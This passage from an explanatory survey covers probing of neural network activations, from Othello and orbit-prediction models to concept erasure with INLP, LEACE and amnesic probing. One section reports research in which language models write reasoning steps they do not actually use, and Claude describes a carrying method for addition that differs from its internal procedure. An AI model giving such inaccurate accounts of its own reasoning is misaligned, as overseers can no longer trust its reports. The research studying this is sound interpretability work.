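The probes recover nearly the whole board, while the inductive bias probe shows that networks rely on it only weakly. These results are compatible because the two methods measure different things. Nanda and colleagues trained their linear probe on 3.5 million games, enough to find even a faint pattern, but a network that learns from 100 examples will use whatever pattern is easiest to reach. Both inductive bias measures depend on how much new data the network gets. With 500 examples instead of 100, the transformer's D-IB rose from 0.624 to 0.853, while its R-IB fell from 0.703 to 0.578.

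Vafa and colleagues' networks also held information about the board. After training to judge which player had more discs, the transformer was right 95.6% of the time if it had first learned to predict moves and 75.4% if it had not.

The editing experiments don't contradict the coarsening either. Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues both judged an edit by whether the network then predicted the moves that were legal on the edited board. The edits' success shows that the network uses the discs to find legal moves, but not that it uses differences between boards that allow the same moves.

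The probe's 99.6% accuracy is an average over single squares, and a board has 64 of them, so the probe gets about one square wrong in every four boards. Nanda and colleagues found that the probe's accuracy dropped near the end of the game. From about move 30, the network more and more often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Even then, editing the network's representation of the board changed the predicted moves as expected, with 0.112 errors against 1.988, so the network was still using the board.

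The disagreement is about what counts as learning the board. Othello-GPT has learned it in the sense that the board can be recovered from the network and affects its next move. The networks of Vafa and colleagues have learned it only in part, if learning the board means building on it whenever the network learns something new. The comparison is indirect, because their networks were larger than Othello-GPT and the test used closely related openings. A more direct test would check, in one network, whether the probe's errors fall mostly on squares that don't affect the legal moves.

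### Image classes that shrink towards a point

An image classifier can merge many more inputs than an Othello network, since thousands of different pictures require the same label. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 classifiers, using three designs and seven data sets. They kept training long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. The loss can still fall then, because the network can assign higher probability to the correct labels.

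During this phase, the last-layer activations for images of the same class moved closer and closer to their class average. Papyan and colleagues call this *neural collapse*. They measure it with

$$\frac{1}{C}\,\text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ describes how much activations vary within a class, $\Sigma_B$ describes how much the class averages differ, and $\dagger$ marks a form of matrix inverse. With a single activation, this is the variance within classes divided by the variance between them, and then by $C$.

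The class averages also moved to equal distances from the overall average, with equal angles between them. For $C$ classes, the cosine of each angle approached $-1/(C-1)$, which is −0.11 for ten classes. In a fully collapsed network that sorts pictures of animals and vehicles, cats would be no closer to dogs than to trucks, because the labels contain no information about what cats and dogs have in common.

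So training can favour merging as well as permit it. Test accuracy also rose in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and data set, and the median change over all 21 was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. But on ImageNet, the largest data set, accuracy fell for two of the three network designs, in one case from 65.04% to 62.38%.

A probe can still find differences within a class after collapse. Suppose a network has one activation, and two breeds of dog produce the values 4 and 6 early in training and 4.9 and 5.1 later. The variance within the class has fallen by 99%, but a linear probe with a threshold of 5 can still separate the breeds perfectly. The difference is now small compared with the differences between classes, though, and other variation could easily hide it.

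Papyan and colleagues measured the collapse on training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse does not always appear on test images. It also describes several settings in which more collapse on the training images went with worse results on test images or new tasks. Worse results would be expected on a new task that depends on a distinction the old labels ignored. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), whether collapse occurs depends on the network size, the loss and the training method.

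### When one label covers different conditions

Merging cases within a class can be dangerous if people need to tell them apart. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in X-rays in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Hidden stratification means that a class contains unlabelled subclasses, and a model may do badly on one of them while its average score looks good.

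The clearest example is pneumothorax, in which air around a lung makes it collapse. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray. In the test data, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. The researchers scored a classifier by the probability that it ranks a random case with the condition above a random case without it. The score was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The classifier was worse at finding untreated cases, which can be fatal, than treated ones.

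A second classifier found 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 38 of the 643 cases, so missing about four of them barely affected the average.

In both examples, the subclasses share a required output, so the labels don't directly train the network to keep them apart. To check whether the pneumothorax classifier had kept them apart anyway, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the pneumothorax images by their activations just before the final output. In a cluster with many errors, only 17% of the images had drains, compared with 84% in a cluster with few errors. The activations had therefore kept much of the distinction between treated and untreated patients, probably because a drain is a good clue to the diagnosis. The classifier failed because it relied on the drain rather than because it had merged the two groups.

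The same method did not work on a set of bone X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". The classifier scored 0.98 on abnormal cases with metal hardware and 0.76 on cases of joint degeneration. Yet hardware was about equally common in the cluster with many errors (29%) and the one with few (26%). The network may still have kept the distinction, since clustering finds only the most prominent differences, and a probe trained on labelled examples of hardware might detect it.

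Medical researchers still face this problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the subgroups on which models fail often don't match the information developers have about their patients and scans. Searching the activations for these subgroups is also difficult. Training pushes networks to ignore variation that is irrelevant to the label, and the missing subgroup may differ from the others in exactly that variation, which *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) calls a paradox.

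### Distinctions that survive without being needed

Networks also keep many distinctions that their task doesn't require. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images of objects that varied independently in shape, texture and colour. They trained each network to classify one of these features, then used linear probes to decode all three. The feature the network was trained to classify became easier to decode than in an untrained network, unless it was already perfectly decodable. The other two became harder to decode, but the probes still decoded them better than chance.

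Features the task doesn't need can survive training partly because the network's random initial layers already pass on much of the image. Colour was perfectly decodable from some layers before training. Training weakened the unneeded features but did not remove them.

Training does not always preserve a useful feature, either. In another experiment, shape and colour always went together, so either one was enough to predict the label. After training, colour was almost perfectly decodable. Shape was much less decodable, and in some layers it was harder to decode than before training. When shape and texture went together, the networks favoured shape. In both cases, they favoured the feature that had been easier to decode before training.

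Networks can even rely more on an easy feature than on a more reliable one. Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. A weighted sum of the first 16 was enough to compute the easy feature, while the hard feature required a nonlinear combination of the other 16. The network relied mainly on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard feature matched it 90% of the time. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) builds on these experiments and reports other influences on what networks represent, such as the order in which they learn features.

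In the experiment with 32 inputs, the probes could read the easy feature fairly well even when it was unrelated to the label. They could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. Yet the probes could recover a single input's value about 80% of the time, even if the input belonged to a feature that did not help predict the label. The network had kept much of the input information needed for the hard feature without computing the feature itself. An intermediate variable, such as a running total or the force on a planet, also has to be computed from the inputs, so finding those inputs in the activations is no evidence that the network has computed the variable.

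## Using probes to tell rival procedures apart

When a probe finds an intermediate variable that a network had to compute from its inputs, the variable is a clue to the network's procedure. Such clues are most useful when two procedures give the same answers but compute different intermediate variables. A researcher can list the variables each procedure computes and train the same kind of probe for each variable. If one procedure's variables are much easier to read from the network, the network's own procedure is probably closer to that one.

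Comparing two procedures is safer than testing one, because their variables are often correlated. Suppose a network computes only $b$, but a researcher probes for $a$. If the correlation between $a$ and $b$ is $\rho$, a linear probe can use $b$ as a stand-in for $a$ and reach

$$R^2 = \rho^2$$

If $a$ and $b$ have a correlation of 0.95, a probe for $a$ reaches an $R^2$ of 0.90, which looks like a success even though the network never computes $a$. A probe for $b$ would reach an $R^2$ of 1, so testing both would reveal the mistake.

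### Two ways to do a sum

In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) used this method to study arithmetic. Their networks read expressions such as "(five minus ((two minus three) plus seven))" one word or bracket at a time and output the result.

There are at least two ways to solve such an expression from left to right. A recursive solver works out each bracket separately and sets aside its result so far whenever a new bracket opens. A cumulative solver keeps one running total for the whole expression and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it appears. It must track whether to add or subtract, since a minus in front of a bracket reverses the signs inside.

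| After reading | Recursive: result in the current bracket | Cumulative: running total |
|---|---|---|
| five | 5 | 5 |
| two | 2 | 3 |
| three | −1 | 6 |
| seven | 6 | −1 |
| the last bracket | −1 | −1 |

After "three", the recursive solver has computed 2 − 3 = −1 and set aside the 5. The cumulative solver has computed 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. Both give −1 as the final answer, so we can't tell from that answer which procedure produced it.

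Hupkes and colleagues analysed a gated recurrent unit, a type of recurrent network, that passed only 15 activations from one word to the next. It had learned from expressions with up to seven numbers, and its loss depended only on the final result. They trained linear probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict the value that each solver would hold after each word.

The probes predicted the cumulative values better. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, longer than any in training, the correlation between the predicted and correct values was 0.95 for the cumulative solver and 0.52 for the recursive one. Another probe predicted whether the cumulative solver would be adding or subtracting at a given point. It was right at least 98% of the time for expressions with up to five numbers and 93% of the time for those with nine.

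However, the cumulative probes did badly on right-branching expressions, in which all the brackets close at the end, such as "(5 − (2 − (3 − 7)))". These should be the easiest for a cumulative solver, because no number follows a closing bracket, so the solver never has to go back to an earlier sign. The network also made larger errors on them.

The probes did very well on left-branching expressions such as "(((5 − 2) − 3) − 7)", but this doesn't help distinguish the procedures, because both hold 5, 3, 0 and −7 after reading each of the four numbers in turn. The evidence for the cumulative procedure therefore comes mainly from expressions that mix left and right branching.

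The predicted values also changed a little with every word, whereas a cumulative solver's total changes only when it reads a number. Hupkes and colleagues conclude that the network roughly follows the cumulative procedure but takes in information more gradually.

### Predicting orbits with a force or an ellipse

Two procedures can also predict where a planet will be next. The first uses Johannes Kepler's 17th-century description of an orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. It fits an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continues along the curve. The second uses Isaac Newton's later explanation that a force pulls the planet towards the sun. It calculates this pull and works out how the force bends the planet's path. The intermediate variables are the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse in the first procedure and the force in the second.

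Vafa and colleagues, who tested networks on Othello, also trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predicted positions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. The inductive bias probe indicated that the network had not learned Newton's law, and the researchers then trained it to output forces.

In one test, the network received 1% of the true forces on the planets of our solar system and predicted the rest poorly. A simple method with access to the planets' true masses, velocities and positions predicted those forces well from the same amount of data.

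In a larger test, they trained the network to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the network's predictions. Newton's law is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies and $r$ is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not even contain the distance. Another was $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$. When the researchers applied the same search to a model with access to the true masses, velocities and positions, it found Newton's law in every sample.

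Missing information could explain part of this failure. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the network could not infer it from the positions. But two other results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. In the test on our solar system, the predictions were still poor after the researchers rescaled the forces for each planet to remove the effect of its mass. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal their masses, and the resulting formula, $F \propto m_1/e^r$, was still wrong.

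These experiments show that the network doesn't readily apply Newton's law when it learns a new task, but they don't show how it predicts positions so well. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) used linear probes to investigate this.

Liu and colleagues first examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 intervals and given every interval its own vector with random starting values, so the network had to learn from the data which intervals were close together. A linear probe on these vectors recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map cannot calculate distances reliably, let alone forces. They acknowledge that it could hold a better map in a nonlinear form.

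They then trained new transformers that took the coordinates directly as numbers. Each example gave the positions of one planet orbiting a fixed sun at 100 equally spaced times. During training, they added random noise to the past positions so that the networks would learn to handle small errors. Without the noise, errors grew quickly when a network continued an orbit from its own predictions, and the planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity.

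Whether the network used forces depended on how many past positions it could use for each prediction, and correcting the inputs was not enough by itself. Liu and colleagues probed for the strength of the force and its two components. They also probed for the ellipse's long and short half-axes and for a vector that points towards the planet's closest approach to the sun and is longer for more elongated orbits.

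| Positions available | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With two positions, the probes could read the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. With 100 positions, it was the other way round. The same type of network, trained on the same orbits, seems to have learned a procedure like Newton's with two positions and one like Kepler's with 100.

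### Why two positions call for the acceleration

Let $\mathbf{r}_t$ be the planet's current position, $\mathbf{v}$ its velocity, $\mathbf{a}$ its acceleration and $\Delta t$ the time between records. For a short time step, the next and previous positions are approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx \mathbf{r}_t + \mathbf{v}\,\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{a}\,\Delta t^2, \qquad \mathbf{r}_{t-1} \approx \mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{v}\,\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{a}\,\Delta t^2$$

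Adding the two equations cancels the velocity and gives

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}\,\Delta t^2$$

The network already has the two positions on the right-hand side, so it only has to compute the acceleration. For a planet of fixed mass, the acceleration is proportional to the force. In the simulations of Liu and colleagues, it is $\mathbf{a} = -\mathbf{r}/|\mathbf{r}|^3$, so it depends only on the planet's current position.

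For example, take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, with a time step of 0.2. Its current position is (1, 0) and its previous one was (0.9801, −0.1987). If it continued in a straight line, it would reach (1.0199, 0.1987). The acceleration is (−1, 0), and multiplying it by $0.2^2$ gives (−0.04, 0). Adding this to the straight-line position gives a predicted position of (0.9799, 0.1987), very close to the true one, (0.9801, 0.1987).

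A network given two positions could calculate the ellipse first instead of using this formula. The sun's pull is the same in all these simulations, so the two positions and the time between them also determine the ellipse. Calculating it would take more work than calculating the acceleration. With 100 noisy positions, however, fitting an ellipse averages out much of the noise.

### Why a score of 0.9 would mislead

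If Liu and colleagues had tested only the network with 100 positions and probed it only for the force, they would have found an $R^2$ of about 0.9 and might have concluded that the network used Newton's law. Their other results make that conclusion unlikely. Probing the same network for the ellipse gives an $R^2$ of 0.998, and probing a network with two positions for the force gives 0.999. An $R^2$ of 0.9 leaves 10% of the variation unexplained, about a hundred times as much as 0.999 does.

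A probe can score 0.9 even if the network never calculates the force, because the force depends on the planet's position, which is one of the network's inputs. If a layer transforms the position for some other purpose, a probe can use the result to estimate the force fairly well. Liu and colleagues also report the highest $R^2$ from many places in the network, so a probe has many chances to find a useful combination.

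Even the score of 0.999 has a possible weakness. The formula for the next position can be rearranged as

$$\mathbf{a} \approx \frac{\mathbf{r}_{t+1} - 2\mathbf{r}_t + \mathbf{r}_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}$$

Each component of the force is a weighted sum of three positions, the predicted one and the two past ones. If a late layer holds all three, a linear probe can recover the components however the network made its prediction. The probe for the strength of the force is better evidence, because no weighted sum of these positions gives the strength.

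The networks given more past positions also predicted orbits more accurately. Someone who chose a network by its task score would therefore choose one that fits ellipses. This is a sensible choice for predicting more orbits of the same kind, but Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that calculates forces would do better in situations unlike its training data.

They name several limits of their work. Their simulations use a single time step, whereas Vafa and colleagues used two. A probe can show that a network represents the force, but the network does not output Newton's equations. Probing also "requires us to know what to look for a priori".

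### Do language models follow the steps they write?

When a language model writes out its reasoning, researchers can treat the text as a hypothesis about how the model reaches its answer. They can list the intermediate results in the text and check whether the model also holds them internally or reaches the answer in some other way.

Questions that combine two facts are a simple test of which procedure a model uses. To answer "Who is the mother of the spouse of Hailey Bieber?", a model can recall that her spouse is Justin Bieber and then that his mother is Pattie Mallette. It might instead have learned a direct link from the question to the answer. Only the first procedure uses the intermediate answer, Justin Bieber.

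In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a case where a model does use the bridging fact. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, as it worked out that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. They found an internal step that represented "Texas" and were able to manipulate it. They used circuit tracing, which differs from probing in that it follows how features inside the model contribute to one another and to the output.

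Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, used probes to check many such questions in three smaller models. They trained linear probes on questions that need only one fact, such as who Hailey Bieber's spouse is. The probe predicted the first token of the answer from the activations at the last token of "Hailey Bieber". They then applied it to two-fact questions, using the activations at the same name in the question and in the first step of the model's written reasoning. If the probe predicted the bridging fact in either place, they counted the model as using that fact internally.

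Their second test was multiplication of two-digit numbers. To multiply 47 by 36, a model has to write the partial products, 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 30 = 1,410, and then their sum, 1,692. It could add the numbers it has written or recall the answer. Hong and colleagues changed one of the partial products by up to 9 and let the model continue. If 282 becomes 285, a model that adds the displayed numbers should write 1,695. They then trained a linear probe to predict the results of these tests from the activations just before the model writes the sum.

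The next table shows how often the probe and the written reasoning indicated that the model was following the intended steps. For multiplication, the written reasoning counts as following them if its partial products add up to the final answer.

| Task and model | Probe and text | Probe only | Text only | Neither | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts, Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2% | 17.5% | 32.0% | 38.4% | 20.0% |
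| Two facts, Qwen3 8B | 11.1% | 0.1% | 42.9% | 45.9% | 27.4% |
| Two facts, Gemma 2 9B | 16.4% | 0.0% | 54.3% | 29.3% | 32.9% |
| Multiplication, Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2% | 26.2% | 7.9% | 53.7% | 34.7% |
| Multiplication, Qwen3 8B | 58.4% | 7.9% | 23.6% | 10.2% | 76.3% |
| Multiplication, Gemma 2 9B | 54.4% | 6.0% | 15.8% | 23.8% | 62.9% |

On the two-fact questions, the models often wrote down a bridging fact that the probe did not find. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models reached their answers by a shortcut. This is limited evidence because the probe reads only two positions. A model that writes "Justin" must have activations just before that word that make it probable, so the name cannot be missing from the model altogether. The result more strongly suggests that the models had not retrieved the bridging fact by the time they finished reading Hailey Bieber's name.

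The multiplication test more directly addresses which procedure a model follows. When the partial products added up to the model's answer, the probe attributed 29% of Qwen3's answers and 23% of Gemma 2's to direct recall. A reader would find nothing wrong with these calculations. Llama 3.1 more often had the opposite problem, using the partial products but making a mistake when writing their sum.

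Hong and colleagues trained this probe to predict how the model would respond to a changed number, rather than to detect an intermediate variable, so any errors in that test carry over to the probe. They labelled every case where the sum did not match the changed number as direct recall, but a model that tried to add the numbers and made a mistake would get the same label. Across the tasks, the probes were right on 83% to 91% of held-out examples, so some of the disagreements in the table are probably probe errors.

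Hong and colleagues also rewarded models for written reasoning that matched the probe. Agreement improved in both tasks. On the two-fact questions, the largest change in Qwen3 was that it stopped writing steps that the probe did not detect. In multiplication, it more often began to use the partial products it wrote. Training a model against a probe could also change the probe's output without changing the model's procedure, so the researchers used interventions to check these changes.

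### Correct answers with or without the written steps

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that a model can do very well without depending on its written steps. They put an error into one step, cut off all the later ones, and measured the model's preference for the right answer over the best wrong one. If $m_{\text{clean}}$ is this preference with the original reasoning and $m_{\text{corrupt}}$ is the preference with the error, the relative loss is

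$$100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}$$

When researchers introduced an error into the written reasoning for a set of logic puzzles, Llama 3.1's preference for the right answer fell by 84.3% on average, so its answers depended heavily on the written steps. Gemma 2 was right on 99.0% of the puzzles, but its preference for the right answer rose by 52.5% on average with the error. It must have been getting the answer from something other than the altered step.

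Gemma 2 showed a different mismatch on a task with nested brackets. To solve it step by step, a model must track how many brackets are still open. A linear probe recovered this number with 82.0% accuracy, but the model solved none of the problems when it wrote out its reasoning. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model held the right information but failed to use it to produce an answer. But they took the labels from the written steps and read the activations at the end of each step, so the probe may have found a number the model had just read.

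A model can also give a wrong account of its own procedure. In 2025, Anthropic reported how Claude adds numbers such as 36 and 59. One path in the network estimates the approximate size of the sum, while another works out its last digit. Together these determine the answer, because any ten consecutive numbers include only one that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

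This explanation describes a correct way to add that leads to the same answer, so only examining the network's internal computation could show that Claude had added another way. *Language model mysteries revealed*, a short summary of the research, notes that the methods for examining this computation capture only part of it.

### Models that reason without text

Some newer models do their intermediate reasoning in vectors instead of words, which researchers call latent chain-of-thought. These models leave no written reasoning to compare with the activations, so probes are one of the few ways to find out whether they work step by step.

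Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a method of this kind called CODI. During training, the same model learns to solve problems both by writing out every step and by producing a fixed number of vectors (six in the main experiments) before answering. Training pushes the activations just before the answer to be similar in both cases.

The task was a chain of calculations in which every step needs the result of the one before. From the inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the model has to compute

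$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

where "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. With inputs 7, 9 and 4, the first step gives 7 × 9 + 1 = 64, which leaves 14. The second gives 14 × 4 + 1 = 57, so the answer is 7. A model that works step by step should hold 14 before it answers.

Liang and Pan looked for these intermediate results with linear probes and the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to activations from earlier in the network. In two-step problems, the logit lens gave the correct intermediate result an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71 at each of the six vectors. The linear probes identified it with near certainty from the second layer on. They could not recover the last input from the six vectors, but they could recover it clearly at the position where the model answers. The model therefore seems to compute the intermediate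 result first and combine it with the last input only at the end.

In problems with three steps, the probes could read both intermediate results. With four or more steps, they found only the last one or two, even in problems with 31 steps. Giving the model up to 20 vectors instead of six did not reliably change this.

The early results might disappear because a step can turn different intermediate results into the same one. Suppose the next input is 10. The intermediate results 3 and 8 then both lead to 31, since 3 × 10 + 1 = 31 and 8 × 10 + 1 = 81, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 50. Multiplying by 10 reduces the 50 possible results to five. More generally, if the input and 50 have a greatest common divisor of $d$, the step merges results in groups of $d$. Of the inputs from 1 to 49, only 20 have no common factor with 50, so about 59% of random steps merge some results. The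 chance that none of the last four steps does so is $(20/49)^4$, or about 3%. The answer therefore depends mostly on the last few inputs, and a model can do well while computing much less than the full chain.

When the divisor is a prime number such as 41 instead of 50, no step merges results, and every input still matters. The model's accuracy dropped sharply on these problems, and probes could no longer read even the last intermediate result. Liang and Pan found the same pattern when they replaced the arithmetic with lookup tables and varied how many of the tables merged results.

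These findings suggest that CODI works step by step on short problems and takes a partial route on long ones if the problem allows it. They come from small models on artificial tasks and one kind of latent reasoning. The model may hold the early results in a form that neither the linear probes nor the logit lens can detect.

### The procedure that nobody thought of

Comparing two procedures can show which is closer to what the network does, but the network may use neither. Suppose the network actually computes an intermediate variable $c$, which has a correlation of 0.9 with a variable from the first procedure and 0.6 with one from the second. Linear probes could then reach an $R^2$ of 0.81 for the first variable and 0.36 for the second, but concluding from these scores that the network uses the first procedure would be wrong.

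A researcher studying how a model adds might reasonably assume that it either carries the 1 or has memorized the answer. If she probed only for the variables of these two procedures, she would not discover that the model estimates the sum and works out the last digit separately. She might even find the carried 1, since the last digits of the two inputs determine it.

A network can also use more than one procedure. It might fit ellipses to some orbits and calculate forces for others, or do both and combine the results. An average probe score over all inputs would then hide the difference, so separate scores for groups of inputs are more informative. In the arithmetic study, for example, the cumulative procedure fitted some shapes of expression well and others badly.

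Such failures are often the best hint that a procedure is missing from the list. Hupkes and colleagues could see that their description needed refining from the poor fit on right-branching expressions and the gradual changes in the predicted values. The size of the winning score also matters, because an $R^2$ of 0.999 leaves much less room for an unknown third variable than one of 0.9.

Researchers can partly automate the search for new candidates. Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, rather than guesswork, to find the formulas that their network's force predictions followed, but they still had to choose the variables, which were the two masses and the distance. Liu and colleagues suggest using a second network or a symbolic search to look for simple relations in the activations without human guidance. They describe this as a challenging, unsolved problem for large networks trained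 on varied data.

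## From a distinction that is kept to one that is used

A researcher who has found the right candidate still has to check that the network uses it, because a probe can read information that the later layers don't use.

### Properties that cannot help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, built training data in which a chosen property never varied and so could not help with the task. They started from MNLI, a data set for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They made similar sets in which every subject, or every direct object, was singular. For comparison, they trained the same networks on random MNLI samples of the same size.

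They then probed all the networks with new sentences, half of them in each class, so guessing would score 50%. These are the results for a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence:

| Property | Probe accuracy, ordinary training data | Probe accuracy, property held constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Singular or plural subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
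| Singular or plural object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Across four network designs, probe results for the two kinds of training differed by at most about 2.6 points. A probe therefore gives almost the same result whether or not the property could have helped.

Much of the information came from the word vectors, which other researchers had already trained on a large amount of text. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to about 61–64%. This was still above chance, and holding the tense constant in training again made hardly any difference. Some present-tense sentences probably remained after sorting, because the automatic labels used to sort the sentences agreed with the standard labels for tense only 89% of the time.

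Ravichander and colleagues removed this doubt with an artificial task, in which networks read two strings of the letters *a* and *b* and judged whether they began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* at a random position after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The *c* was unrelated to the answer, yet a probe could tell whether a string contained one considerably more often than chance. When they shrank the network's representation from 600 units to 10, the task score stayed about the same but the probe's accuracy fell. Networks with spare capacity seem to retain information that the task doesn't require.

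### Erasing a direction

One way to test for use is to remove the distinction and watch the output. If a linear probe has the weights $w$, a researcher can replace each vector $h$ with

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

This is a projection. Afterwards $w \cdot h'$ is zero for every input, so the probe has nothing left to go on.

A different linear probe may still succeed. In the invented network from the earlier example, past tense adds (2, 0) to a vector and each step up in sentence length adds (2, 2). Logistic regression with $w = (1, -1)$ separated the tenses perfectly. The third column of the table shows what is left after projecting out this direction.

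| Sentence | Original vector | After one projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, present | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Short, past | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Medium, present | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Medium, past | (4, 2) | (3, 3) | (3, 2) |
| Long, present | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (5, 4) |
| Long, past | (6, 4) | (5, 5) | (5, 4) |

A new probe that answers "past" whenever the first activation is above 2.5 gets four of the six sentences right. In *Null It Out* (2020), Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues therefore repeat the step. They train a probe, project out its direction, train another probe on the result, and continue until no linear probe beats the majority baseline. They call this method iterative nullspace projection (INLP). In the example, the second round removes the direction (1, 1) and turns every vector into (0, 0), which erases the length as well as the tense.

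Nora Belrose and colleagues found a way to do this in one step, which they describe in *LEACE* (2023). For two classes, their formula amounts to

$$h' = h - \big(u \cdot (h - \mu)\big)\,\theta, \qquad u = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\theta}{\theta \cdot \Sigma^{-1}\theta}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of all the vectors, $\theta$ is the difference between the class means, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. After the edit, both classes have the same mean, and no linear probe can reach a lower loss than one that ignores the activations. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that among all edits that use only weighted sums and constants, LEACE achieves this with the smallest average squared change.

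In the example, $u$ is (½, −½). LEACE moves the vector of each past-tense sentence by (−1, 0) and that of each present-tense sentence by (1, 0), so sentences of the same length end up with the same vector, and length is as easy to read from it as before. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that LEACE reduces to projecting out a single direction if the activations have mean zero, equal variances and no correlations.

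LEACE's erasure is exact only for linear probes. In the earlier example of active and passive sentences, both classes have the same mean, so LEACE would change nothing and a nonlinear probe could still detect the voice.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used repeated projection to test which grammatical properties BERT relies on when it predicts words. They removed a property from BERT's last-layer vectors and passed the edited vectors to the final step, which turns a vector into a word. If this step uses the property, BERT should predict words less accurately.

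Removing anything from a vector can do damage, so for comparison they also tested removing the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT's accuracy was about 94%, because in this experiment its input included the word it had to output.

| Property | Majority baseline | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
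|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical link to another word | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

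Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's score by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by about 4. A probe could identify phrase boundaries far better than the baseline, but removing that information did not lower the score. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in score (0.085), although six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

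The method reaches its limit in the first row, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors ruins word prediction whichever directions are removed. Elazar and colleagues got a similar result from a second control, in which they gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech, to 97.3%, but reached only 73.8% for grammatical links, so removing the links had taken out other information too. This control is lenient because the labels themselves help to predict words. Adding them to unedited vectors raised accuracy by 3–4 points.

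BERT's mistakes were also the kind you would expect from a model that has lost track of parts of speech. In another version of the experiment, the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict. Removing part-of-speech information then lowered its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, its prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" or from "of" to "say".

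The result for phrase boundaries shows only that the last step does not need a linear trace of them when the word is visible to BERT. When the word was hidden, removing information about where phrases end lowered the score by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions, and phrase boundaries mattered most in the middle layers. BERT may well use them there and no longer need them at the end.

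### Swapping activations between inputs

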